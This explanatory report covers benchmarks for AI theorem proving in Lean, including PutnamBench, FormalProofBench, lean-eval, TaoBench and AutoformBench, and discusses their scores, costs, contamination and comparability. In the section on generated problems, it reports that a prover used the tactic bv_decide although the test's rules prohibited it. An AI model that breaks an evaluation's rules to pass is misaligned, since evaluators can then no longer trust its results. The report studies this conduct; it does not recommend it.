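| Benchmark | Lean statements | Source | Level | Recent high score |
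|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488, half for testing | Mostly school competitions | High school | 100% (July 2026) |
| PutnamBench | 672 | Putnam competition | Undergraduate competition | 100% (August 2026) |
| FormalProofBench | 200, half private | Textbooks and qualifying exams | Advanced undergraduate and graduate | 100% of the private half (October 2026) |
| FATE-H | 100 | Abstract algebra | Graduate | 87% (July 2026) |
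| FATE-X | 100 | Abstract algebra | Doctoral | 43% (October 2026) |
| lean-eval | Still growing | Known theorems | Textbook to research | 264 solved (September 2026) |

### School competitions

miniF2F appeared in 2021. Its problems range from routine algebra to the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the best prover at the time solved 29.2% of the test half. In July 2025 Seed-Prover reached 99.6%. A year later Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* announced 100% on both halves for a model that anyone can download.

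Even scores from a year or two ago are a poor guide to current systems. In 2025, the best system proved only 16.46% of the 5,560 statements in FormalMATH.

### The Putnam competition

Students taking the Putnam get six hours for 12 problems, and the median score is typically zero out of 120. When *PutnamBench* came out in 2024, GPT-4o solved one of its Lean problems, given ten attempts at each. Its developers tested several methods, which together solved less than 1% of the problems.

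GPT-4o did prove one of the easiest problems ever set in the competition. The task is to show that if a and b are integers greater than 1, then ab can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. Almost all of the difficulty is in finding suitable values of x, y and z. GPT-4o's proof used x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, and verified the algebra with routine tactics.

Progress after that was fast. The table includes Hilbert, the system that splits theorems into lemmas, and Logical Intelligence's Aleph.

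| Date | System | Solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | – |
| November 2025 | Aleph | 500 of 660 | – |
| January 2026 | Aleph | 668 of 672 | $68 |
| July 2026 | Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | $4 |
| August 2026 | Aleph | 672 of 672 | $74 |
| October 2026 | h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 of 672 | $1.08 |

For the August run, Logical Intelligence first limited Aleph to $100 per problem. It restarted the failed problems with a limit of $300, then $1,000, and allowed up to $500 more for each of the last few. The cheapest proof cost 9 cents and the most expensive $1,468.74. Aleph averaged a little over six hours and 2,538 calls to Lean per problem, and the slowest problem took almost three days. The company sent the results to PutnamBench's developers for verification.

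Aleph's whole run cost about $49,700. At h1's average cost, 672 problems come to about $726, so h1 solved 89% of the benchmark for about 1.5% of what Aleph's run cost. The two systems used different models, so this comparison doesn't show which design is better, but it does suggest that the last few problems can cost far more than all the others.

Mistral AI makes a similar comparison lower down the table. Leanstral solved only seven more problems than Seed-Prover 1.5 did at its high setting, but cost about $4 per problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more for Seed-Prover.

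In the January run that reached 668, Aleph found counterexamples to 15 of PutnamBench's 672 formal statements, according to Logical Intelligence, so no prover could have solved more than 657 without corrections. For the August run, the company reports 28 statements that did not match the original English problem. It is unclear whether these include the earlier 15.

Aleph could find such mismatches because it had both the English and Lean versions. It proposed corrections, people at the company checked them, and PutnamBench's developers accepted all 28. Aleph therefore got its perfect score on a corrected benchmark, while earlier provers faced some statements that nobody could prove. The costs leave out whatever Aleph spent on the 28 problems before the corrections.

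### Graduate textbooks and exams

*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026) covers graduate-level mathematics instead of competition problems. Of its 200 problems, 116 are in analysis or probability, and the rest cover number theory, logic, algebra and algebraic geometry. Six experienced Lean users wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each statement.

A model receives each problem in English and in Lean, but without a proof. It has 40 turns to search Mathlib and test code. It can submit only one final proof, with no partial credit.

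One problem is to find a bounded continuous function f on the positive numbers that tends to zero so slowly that |f|^p has an infinite integral for every p > 0. The function f(x) = 1/log(x + 2) works, because the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of x. A person could explain this in a few lines, but one Lean proof by a model takes 66 lines, most of them about the infinite integral.

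Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest in the original study, at 33.5%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 18.5%. The next table shows selected results from the October 29, 2026 leaderboard in Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026). It covers only the private half of the benchmark, which has 100 problems.

| System | Solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | $0.56 | 5 min 48 s |
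| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100 | $0.96 | 5 min 51 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | $2.70 | 7 min 58 s |
| Aleph | 100 | $9.35 | 18 min 28 s |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99 | $0.23 | 4 min 45 s |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 91 | $0.47 | 8 min 16 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | $0.78 | 14 min 49 s |
| DeepSeek V4 | 16 | $0.14 | 7 min 3 s |

Vals AI warns against comparing these scores with those from earlier versions of the benchmark, but a rise from a third of the problems to all of them is too large to come from revisions alone. Proofs also became faster and cheaper than those of Claude Opus 4.5, which averaged 67 minutes and $1.34 per problem.

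Eight systems now score 99 or 100, so the benchmark is saturated, and differences in cost are more informative than differences in score. A low score may not mean that a system is weak at mathematics. DeepSeek V4 scored low because it usually ran out of turns without submitting anything, but it proved nearly everything it did submit.

A minor rule can change the order near the top of the leaderboard. The tactic `native_decide` proves a goal by running compiled code, so a proof that uses it relies on Lean's compiler as well as the kernel. Vals AI originally rejected such proofs but later accepted them because its instructions had not forbidden them, and seven models gained one problem each. Scores on this leaderboard may therefore include proofs that the kernel did not fully check.

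### Doctoral algebra and research theorems

The two FATE benchmarks cover group, ring and module theory. Leanstral solved 87 of the 100 graduate-level problems in FATE-H. On the doctoral-level FATE-X, h1 scored 43 with a model far from the strongest available, so stronger models would probably do better.

lean-eval goes further and includes research theorems. According to Lean's introduction to the benchmark, its problems should be hard but usually not open, preferably with a published proof. People must be able to state them mostly with definitions that Mathlib already has, plus perhaps a page of extra ones. Theorems that need much more missing theory are the subject of a separate benchmark by Arnal and colleagues. Anyone can submit a solution, and Comparator decides whether it counts.

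The lean-eval benchmark is biased against Aristotle, a prover made by the company Harmonic, because the organizers typically dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it with a single query. Aristotle's position on the leaderboard therefore understates its ability.

In June 2026 Seed Prover led Lean's leaderboard with 45 solved problems. They included Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria, both standard results in university courses. By early September the company Axiom's prover led with 264. Lean's list of its solutions includes these theorems:

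- Mihăilescu's theorem, which concerns the equation x^m = y^n + 1, where x and y are positive integers and both exponents are greater than 1. The only solution is 3² = 2³ + 1.
- The three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved only in 2025.
- The existence of an algorithm that multiplies two n-digit numbers in time proportional to n log n, compared with n² for the school method.

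The organizers kept adding problems, so the increase from 45 to 264 does not measure progress on a fixed test. *Live Lean Triathlon*, a paper about another benchmark, gives lean-eval's size as 60, so most of the 264 must have been added later. But the list shows that systems can now write formal proofs of much deeper theorems than those in PutnamBench or FormalProofBench.

Many entries come from teams that use several models. The Humanfia team, for example, combined Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in a program that repeatedly splits a theorem into smaller parts. For some theorems, the team first gave the models the relevant papers, a few Lean lemmas and notes on how the proof should go. The models wrote the proofs, but a ranking of such entries compares the teams and their preparation as well as the models.

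### Why the scores are hard to compare

The k in pass@k originally counted separate proofs written by a model. Researchers now use it inconsistently, as Jason Rute, a researcher in the field, explains in the forum thread *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos* (Xue, 2026). Some count each run of an agent as one attempt, even if the agent calls a model thousands of times. Others write something like pass@64×1000, for 64 runs with up to 1,000 calls each. Rute points out that Hilbert and Aleph used similar methods and similarly large budgets but reported very different values of k.

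The length of each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. Mistral AI tested Leanstral on PutnamBench with different token limits per attempt, and all the results count as pass@8.

| Tokens allowed per attempt | Problems solved, out of 672 |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

Systems also differ in the help they get. On PutnamBench, some systems start from a proof in prose, and scores depend on whether the problem statement includes the answer. In Vals AI's test, the general models had no internet access and had to fit everything into a single proof, while Aleph and Aristotle could prove helper lemmas separately.

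Aristotle could also search the web, because Harmonic offers no way to turn this off, and it did so on 60 of the 100 problems. It scored 86 overall and solved all 40 problems on which it did not search. Searching may have helped on some of the other 60, but Aristotle probably searched mainly when a problem was hard.

The general models and Aleph also worked in Lean 4.25.2, while Aristotle worked in Lean 4.28 with a different version of Mathlib. A newer library may already contain a lemma that other systems have to prove. Lean's own benchmark accepts solutions in two versions. Its organizers check that each statement compiles in both, but not that its meaning is the same.

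These problems make rankings across papers unreliable. Jiang and colleagues conclude that results from different provers are not directly interchangeable, because the formal language, the translation of the problems, the library, the budget and the unit of evaluation all vary. The general models on Vals AI's leaderboard are easier to compare, since they are all tested with the same statements, tools, library and limit of 40 turns.

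### How much do extra attempts help?

Suppose two provers each solve 5 of 100 theorems on average with one attempt at each. The first has a 5% chance of proving each theorem, while the second has a 50% chance on ten theorems and no chance on the other 90. If the attempts at each theorem are independent, the expected results are as follows.

| Theorems solved, out of 100 | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
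|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every theorem | 5 | 34 | 96 | 99.9 |
| 50% chance on ten, none on the rest | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The first prover eventually solves nearly everything, while the second stops improving almost immediately. A pass@1 score cannot distinguish between them.

Real provers fall somewhere in between. The 5% calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but a real prover's attempts all come from the same model and share its gaps in knowledge. If the model lacks the key idea or keeps using the same unhelpful lemma, it will tend to fail again for the same reason. So after several failures on a theorem, the next attempt usually has a lower chance of success than the model's average.

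Different setups can also solve many of the same problems. In G-Research's *The Three Horsemen*, the best setup for running AI coding agents on PutnamBench produced 213 proofs, and pooling the results of every setup raised the total only to 220. A second setup with the same success rate, but whose successes were independent of the first's, would have raised it to almost 360. Some of the other setups may have been weaker, but they evidently solved mostly the same problems as the best one. A pooled total is also not the score of any single system.

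Vals AI's tests of Aleph show that a system can solve a problem with a larger budget after repeated attempts with a smaller one fail. In the first run, with limits of $75 and 90 minutes per problem, Aleph solved 99 of the 100. It failed on an exercise about dimension in algebraic geometry, and failed in the same way in three more runs with the same limits. When Vals AI raised the limits to $500 and 24 hours, Aleph solved the exercise in 69 minutes for $113.

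## Do high scores reflect reasoning or familiar material?

Leading provers did about as well on a new Putnam exam as on old ones, so memorized proofs probably don't explain most of their success. But many provers, including general models from late 2025, did much worse when familiar mathematics was stated using unfamiliar definitions.

### What kind of familiarity?

A prover that can prove a theorem about x²y + 2y + 1 = 0 could still fail on an equivalent theorem. One possible reason is contamination, since the prover may have memorized a proof of the original.

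A model may also rely on familiar names. The proof uses `Int.le_of_dvd`, which a model may apply correctly because it has seen that name in many other proofs. If a file defined integers and divisibility from scratch, under other names, the model would have to prove that a divisor of 1 cannot exceed 1.

A model may also rely on powerful tactics. It can learn that `linarith` tends to finish goals that look a certain way, yet be unable to prove those goals without it.

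Mathematicians also prefer familiar notation and leave routine algebra to software, so a system that relies on familiar names and automated tactics is not cheating. This reliance matters when someone takes a score as evidence of what the system can do with mathematics written differently. Researchers test for it by changing one feature of a problem and comparing the scores. The altered problem may be harder for everyone, so a drop does not prove a lack of reasoning.

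### Changing only the names

The Natural Number Game is a Lean tutorial in which players build up arithmetic from a few axioms. Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, replaced the names in its 68 problems with random strings. Here is a simplified lemma of the kind found in the game, which says that 0 + n = n:

```
theorem zero_add (n : MyNat) : add zero n = n := by
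  induction n with
  | zero => rw [add_zero]
  | succ d h => rw [add_succ, h]
```

With invented random names, it could become:

```
theorem kQw (n : Vb) : tzR jx n = n := by
  induction n with
  | jx => rw [uPe]
  | mHy d h => rw [wfN, h]
```

Renaming leaves the logic unchanged. The model receives the renamed definitions and earlier theorems, which show that `uPe` means `tzR a jx = a` but don't label `tzR` as addition. The game also allows only basic tactics, so a model can't solve the problem with `linarith`.

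Li tested five models at six levels of garbling, with five attempts per problem at each level. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 showed no statistically significant change in accuracy, though a small drop could have gone undetected. Garbling made all five models take longer to answer, as it would a person.

Solutions to the original game are public, so the two weaker models may have depended on either the hints in the names or recall of a solution. The stronger models evidently needed neither. They might have recognized ordinary arithmetic from its structure, but Li reports that none of them mentioned it or translated the strings back.

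Variable names also matter little when models solve problems in prose. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 18 models all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024, along with altered versions. Some versions had garbled or misleading variable names, such as `surfacearea` for a volume, which lowered accuracy only slightly.

Another version of each problem kept the plan of the solution but changed the setting, and scores fell much further, even for the strongest models. Hao and colleagues conclude that models have trouble carrying a plan over to a new setting. However, the new version can also be harder. One original problem asks for the best proportions of a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, and the answer is a height-to-radius ratio of 2√5/5. The altered buoy has only one cone. The plan is the same, but most students would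 find the algebra harder, because the ratio t is now the root of 15t³ − 32t² + 96t − 128 = 0, about 1.552.

### Rewording the theorem

In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote the formal statements in miniF2F. They produced 5 to 15 new versions of each of the 488 problems, each with a Lean proof that it is equivalent to the original. The changes were things like reordering terms or doing simple algebra.

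The benchmark has a validation half, which developers use when building and choosing models, and a test half. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored 78.4% on the original validation problems and 71.1% on randomly chosen rewrites. On the test half, its score fell only from 61.7% to 59.7%. If the rewrites were just harder, scores should have dropped about equally on both halves. The larger drop on the validation half suggests that the model was more familiar with the original validation problems. Two versions of Goedel-Prover showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

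Rewording a problem can also help. In a few cases, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B failed all 64 attempts on the original statement but succeeded in all 16 on a rewrite. It could prove these theorems but failed because of the original wording. Dividing 64 attempts among eight versions of each test problem raised its score from 66.8% to 68.8%, so a system can partly compensate for its sensitivity to wording without further training.

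For a newer test, *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), experts reformulated 30 university-level problems more substantially. One problem originally required a proof that the weighted averages of three points form a certain triangle. The new version requires a proof that this triangle is the smallest convex set containing the points.

Goedel-Prover-V2 proved six theorems only in their original form and none only in the new form. If both forms were equally easy for it, a split that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. GPT-5.4 proved two only in the original form and one only in the new form, which is no evidence of a difference. The experts intended the reasoning to stay the same, but the new triangle problem also requires the prover to connect convex sets with weighted averages. A lower success rate on that problem therefore wouldn't be due only to the change in wording.

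Familiarity might also be one reason that models correct errors without flagging them when they translate proofs into Lean. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, altered single numbers, symbols or steps in proofs and found that models often restored the original. This isn't clear evidence of contamination, because a model that reads "2x + 3 = 17, so 2x = 16" and writes 2x = 14 may just be doing correct arithmetic.

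### Using unfamiliar definitions

Terence Tao wrote a Lean companion to his textbook *Analysis I* that builds many standard concepts from scratch instead of taking them from Mathlib. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 150 of the companion's exercises with versions that use Mathlib's definitions. The table shows how many exercises some of the models solved.

| Model | Attempts per exercise | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions |
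|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 109 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 104 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 105 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 97 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 91 | 69 |

The study's four specialized provers, one of them run in two modes, lost an average of 26 percentage points, while its three general models lost 17. For the specialized provers, the loss depended on how many new definitions an exercise needed. They solved 68% of the Mathlib versions and 67% of Tao's when an exercise needed none, but 53% and 6% when it needed ten or more.

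An exercise on backwards induction shows that changing definitions can change the length of a proof as well as its notation. Suppose that whenever a property holds for m + 1, it also holds for m. The task is to prove that if the property holds for n, it holds for every m ≤ n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. In Tao's version, m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, and addition is also newly defined. Mathlib supplies basic facts about order and tactics for using them, but in Tao's version the prover has to establish those facts itself, so the proof is much longer even though the two theorems are equivalent.

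A mathematician would also take longer over Tao's version, but their score probably wouldn't fall from 53% to 6%. A student reading the book sees proofs of useful lemmas in each chapter before reaching the exercises, whereas Taylor and colleagues gave the models only the material needed to state each exercise. Part of the gap therefore comes from the missing lemmas.

Mathlib's definitions aren't always easier. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version of the squeeze theorem, about a function trapped between two others with the same limit, in 2 of 128 attempts. It never proved the Mathlib version, which defines limits more generally and abstractly.

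None of these comparisons includes the GPT-6 models or Claude Opus 5.5. These models may do better, especially in an agent that can prove and store helper lemmas, but the published results don't show how much of the gap remains.

### Supplying the missing results

If missing lemmas are the problem, supplying them should help. *TheoremBench* (Pham, Karimov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on classical theorems, giving provers either the theorem alone or the theorem with earlier results used in a known proof as assumptions. The provers had 64 attempts at each theorem.

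| Prover | Theorem alone | With earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

These percentages all fit a set of 57 theorems, so DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B probably proved 3 without the assumed intermediate results and 15 with them. At least some of its failures were therefore due to not having the right intermediate results. But the higher score isn't a purer measure of reasoning, because finding those results is often the main work in a proof, and assuming them may leave only a short final step.

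All four provers were small, and even with the extra results they failed to prove most of the theorems. The extra results did not help Goedel-Prover-SFT, perhaps because it could not use assumptions that looked unlike those in its training data.

### When a tactic does the work

Inequalities are a good test of reliance on tactics because the tactic `nlinarith` can prove many of them automatically. It searches for a way to derive an inequality from known ones and their products, and it often works if the model suggests the right squares. For a² + b² ≥ 2ab, the only hint needed is that (a − b)² is never negative.

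Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, started with 75 fairly simple inequalities and made two variants of each. One variant joins two copies with different variables. From the example above, with all variables positive, this gives

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) ≥ 4abcd

A person can prove that (a² + b²)(c² + d²) ≥ 4abcd by multiplying a² + b² ≥ 2ab by c² + d² ≥ 2cd. A prover that searches for squares has to write the difference between the two sides as (ac − bd)² + (ad − bc)² instead. The other variant changes the variables, for example by replacing a and b with their squares.

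This table shows the percentage solved, with 32 attempts each, of the 25 inequalities based on the fact that the arithmetic mean is never less than the geometric mean.

| Prover | Original | Two copies joined | Variables changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.0 | 58.6 | 52.5 |
| Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B | 59.4 | 11.7 | 45.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 48.6 | 0.4 | 14.0 |

People who had solved the original problems would not see their scores drop this much. The provers' comments often named the right inequality, but their Lean code did not use it and called `nlinarith` instead. OpenAI's o3, working in ordinary language, reliably split similar combined problems into their parts. So the difficulty, at least for these provers, was turning a known idea into a Lean proof.

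Zhao and colleagues then gave several models the Lean proof of the original inequality and report that performance remained poor. But the proof helped one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a great deal. With 128 attempts, it improved on five of the six groups of variants, in one case from 33% to 84%. On the sixth, the joined inequalities in the table, it fell from 19% to 16%.

After further training on about 8,000 proofs of variants of the 25 inequalities, Goedel-Prover-SFT solved 56% of the joined versions of those inequalities with 3,200 attempts, up from 4%. It hardly improved on variants of the other 50, so it had learned to combine particular inequalities rather than inequalities in general.

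### Generating new problems

A program can generate problems that have never appeared anywhere. In *Lean Meets Theoretical Computer Science*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with two families of theorems. In one, the task is to prove that a computing machine with one to four internal states eventually stops, or to prove that it runs forever. It is easy to find out which is true by running the machine, because mathematicians know the most steps any such machine can take before stopping, which is 107 for four states.

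The other family consists of equations that mix arithmetic with operations on binary digits. A simple example is

x + y = (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y)

For 5 and 3 (101 and 011 in binary), XOR gives 110 and AND gives 001, so the right side is 6 + 2 = 8. The generated equations are much longer.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B did best overall, proving 115 of 200 theorems about machines. Its score fell from 34 of 50 for machines with one state to 25 of 50 for machines with four. On the simpler binary equations, it proved 12 of 100 when given a library of useful lemmas. Several small provers proved none of the theorems about machines. Goedel-Prover-SFT once responded with a theorem about an unrelated number sequence, of a kind common in textbooks.

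These scores rule out memorized proofs, but the problems have no familiar counterparts, so nobody can tell how much of the difficulty comes from their novelty. Long calculations with binary digits are tedious for people too. The open models also probably gained little from having 16 attempts, which should have been nearly identical because the models always chose the most likely next token.

Zhang and colleagues also split ten proofs into 356 single steps and asked models to choose the right lemma for each. OpenAI's o4-mini got 352 right, yet it proved only 2 of the 100 full equations. The step test supplied the result of each step, while the full proofs required the model to plan the steps itself. Accumulated small errors don't explain the gap, because a model with 99% accuracy per step should complete roughly two thirds of proofs that take about 36 steps.

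By contrast, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B chose only 258 of the 356 lemmas correctly but proved more full equations. Both successful proofs that Zhang and colleagues discuss used `bv_decide`, a tactic that hands the problem to an automatic solver, although the test's rules prohibited it. In one of them, the model introduced a long list of lemmas it never used. Some of the 12 successes therefore show only that the model found a tactic that worked, not that it could do the algebra.

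### The Putnam competition of December 2025

An exam held after a model's training is a more natural test for contamination. The 2025 Putnam took place on December 6, and no model could have learned the solutions in advance. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that the company's prover solved 8 of the 12 problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. The first eight took between 43 minutes and almost six hours each, and the proofs were 340 to 1,495 lines long.

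Other systems later did similarly well on this exam. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) reports scores both on it and on the older problems in PutnamBench. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 87.9% of the older problems and 11 of the 12 new ones. Goedel-Architect, starting from proofs in prose, solved 88.8% and also 11 of 12. If contamination explained much of their success on the older problems, they should have scored lower on the new exam.

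Twelve problems are too few to rule out a modest effect. If the problems are independent and equally hard, a system that could solve 70% of such problems would get at least 11 of 12 about 8% of the time, and one that could solve only half would do so about 0.3% of the time. Goedel-Architect solved three of the six problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, but that is a different competition and an even smaller sample.

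A new problem can still resemble problems in the training data. Putnam problems reuse many techniques and involve standard concepts that Mathlib mostly covers. Success on the 2025 exam is good evidence that the solutions weren't memorized, but it doesn't contradict the results with Tao's definitions.

People may also have adapted their systems to the exam. After Liu (2026) announced Numina-Lean-Agent's perfect score in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, Joseph Myers asked whether the system's settings had been fixed beforehand. If people had adjusted them after seeing failed attempts, he wrote, the result would look more like a collaboration. Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets after finishing the proofs, and that the agent itself had decided to split up problem A5. Liu did not say whether the system was fixed before the exam or how many attempts it made.

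*MechMath* (2026) also treated Problem A5 differently, setting a limit of $300 for it and $100 for each of the other problems. The paper describes A5 as notoriously difficult because essential theorems were missing. AxiomProver spent more than eight hours on A5, and its 2,054-line proof was the longest of the 12.

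## What happens when the theorem needs mathematics that the library lacks?

In 2026 language models became able to build much of the missing mathematics themselves. The best model in a November test proved 281 of 341 theorems from advanced courses, usually by writing dozens of its own supporting lemmas and definitions. In August a team of Claude agents completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The proof is correct but hard to read, reuse or maintain.

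### What has to exist before the main proof

A contest problem seldom needs a new definition. The Putnam problem about writing ab as xy + xz + yz + 1 involves only integers, and Mathlib already defines the integers and contains many facts about them. But a theorem from a graduate course may concern objects that Mathlib doesn't define. Before work on the theorem can begin, someone has to define those objects and prove the basic facts about them that a textbook takes for granted.

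Càdlàg paths, which appear in the theory of random processes, are a small example. A path is càdlàg if at every moment it is continuous from the right and has a limit from the left. A path that jumps from 0 to 1 at time 1 is càdlàg if its value at time 1 is 1, but not if that value is 0. The definition takes two lines, but it comes with no lemmas, so someone must prove even that the squared length of a càdlàg path is càdlàg.

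Letson, Sarra and colleagues (2026), in *SorryDB*, gave several systems this fact to prove. Gemini 3 Flash with a tool for searching Mathlib cited a lemma that doesn't exist. Without the tool, the same model worked from the definition. Length and squaring are both continuous, so the path's squared length is still continuous from the right, and if the path tends to L from the left, its squared length tends to ‖L‖².

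Proofs of larger theorems need many layers of such facts. By Bézout's theorem, two curves of degrees m and n meet in mn points, under suitable conditions and with the points counted properly. The parabola y = x² and the line y = 0 meet only at the origin, but that point counts twice. A formal proof needs a definition of this count and a theory of how it behaves. One model's proof added 1,740 lines of Lean.

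### AutoformBench

Arnal and colleagues built AutoformBench to measure this kind of work. Its 341 tasks come from 24 sources, many of them MIT course notes, in fields from algebraic geometry to probability. The researchers chose theorems that Mathlib lacks but whose foundations it partly covers.

The experts who wrote and reviewed the formal statements had to correct at least one source, where a formula for the smallest value of a function F on sets lacked two factors of 1/2. For example, if F is 0 on the empty set and −1 on the only other set, the smallest value is −1, but the printed formula gives −2.

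A model receives the Lean statement, its definitions and the textbook's proof. It can edit files, search Mathlib and run Lean, but it has no internet access and can spend at most $200 per task. Of the 341 tasks, 230 have one gap to fill and 111 have several, with a maximum of 59. A task counts as solved only if Lean accepts a proof for every gap.

Some models tended to give up early, so the test program usually prompted them to continue if they had spent less than 10% of the budget. The table's middle column shows what each model would have scored without that prompt. The last column compares costs on the tasks that all nine models solved, with the cheapest model's cost on each task set to 1.

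| Model | Solved, out of 341 | Solved before first giving up | Median relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 269 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 211 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 184 | 5.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 141 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 138 | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 162 | 11.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 146 | 9.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 9.7 |

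Every model solved the same 129 tasks, and none solved another 59. Only Astra solved a further 66, and it missed just one task that another model solved. The relative difficulty of tasks is therefore largely consistent across models. The relative difficulty of subjects is also consistent. Every model solved at least 21 of the 25 tasks in high-dimensional statistics, while in tensor categories Astra solved all 13 tasks and no other model solved more than five. Differences in how well Mathlib covers each subject may explain part of the variation between subjects.

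The average success rate was 66.4% on tasks with one gap and 32.5% on tasks with several. Some drop is expected because a model has to fill every gap in a task. But if models had an independent 66.4% chance of filling each gap, they would have solved only about 18% of the tasks with several gaps. So either success on gaps in the same task is correlated, or many of those gaps are easy. Astra solved 90% of the tasks with one gap and 66% of those with several.

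Tasks with one gap still need a lot of supporting theory. Astra's solutions to them had a median length of 272 lines and used 20 helper lemmas and definitions. Across all its solutions, 94% of the lines that contributed to the proofs were in such helpers, and 73% introduced at least one new definition. Fewer models tended to solve the tasks where Astra's solution was longer (a correlation of −0.84). This fits the view that building the missing theory is the main difficulty, though length is only a rough measure of how much theory a proof needs.

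### Why running Lean matters so much

On the 230 tasks with one gap, Arnal and colleagues also had two models write the whole solution in a single reply, without tools or a chance to revise. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 70.9% in the full test. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1.3%, compared with 64.3%.

The chance of an error grows with the length of a proof, as it does in long addition. A model that gets 99% of lines right would write a faultless 300-line proof only about 5% of the time. Lean rejects a draft with three small mistakes, even if a person might understand and accept it.

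The full test gives a model other advantages besides error messages, including many more turns. To separate the effects of these advantages, Arnal and colleagues removed tools one at a time on 72 tasks. One tool runs fragments of Lean, another builds the complete solution, and a third searches Mathlib.

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All (three runs) | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
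| No tool for running fragments | 45 | 36 |
| No Mathlib search | 44 | 35 |
| No tool for building the solution | 39 | 24 |
| Neither tool for running Lean | 4 | 1 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Without the search tool, the models could still look through Mathlib's files, and Sol did this much more often. The two ways of running Lean can also partly replace each other, but without either, the models solved almost nothing, even though they could still edit files and revise their work over many turns. They therefore need Lean's feedback to find and correct their errors, and extra time to think is not enough.

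Giving the models the textbook proofs made little difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the proofs and 200 without them, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with them and 133 without, apparently with less reasoning effort than in the main test. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong knowledge of mathematics. The textbooks are public, so the models may well have seen many of the proofs during training. They mostly had to work out how to express the arguments in Lean.

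Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs spent their full budget. In the rest, the model stopped trying. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the standard setup. In 18 of the 20 cases where only Claude Code succeeded, both setups followed the same mathematical approach, but the standard one stopped too soon. For Bézout's theorem, it stopped after 442 lines, while Claude Code finished the proof. A score on this benchmark therefore partly reflects how long a system keeps working.

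Rerunning a model doesn't help much. When Arnal and colleagues ran Sol and Gemini three times on the 72 tasks, each model had the same result in all three runs on 69 of them.

### Unfinished proofs and applied mathematics

SorryDB collects gaps that people left in their own proofs, drawn from 78 Lean projects that include research formalizations, courses and software libraries. Letson and colleagues tested systems from around January 2026 on 1,000 recent gaps. With one attempt at each gap, Claude Opus 4.5 filled 7.8%, slightly fewer than the 8.4% that Lean's standard tactics filled without a language model. Feedback from Lean again made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash filled 20.5% with 32 independent attempts, 27.9% when it could use the feedback to revise its proof up to 16 times, and 30.3% when it could also search Mathlib. Together, the systems filled 35.7%.

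These scores are much lower than those on AutoformBench, but the models were older and the rules were stricter, since a solver could not add separate lemmas or load more of the library. SorryDB therefore tests whether a system can work inside someone else's unfinished project, while AutoformBench also tests whether it can extend one. Some of the gaps may also be impossible to fill, because nobody has checked that all the unproved statements are true.

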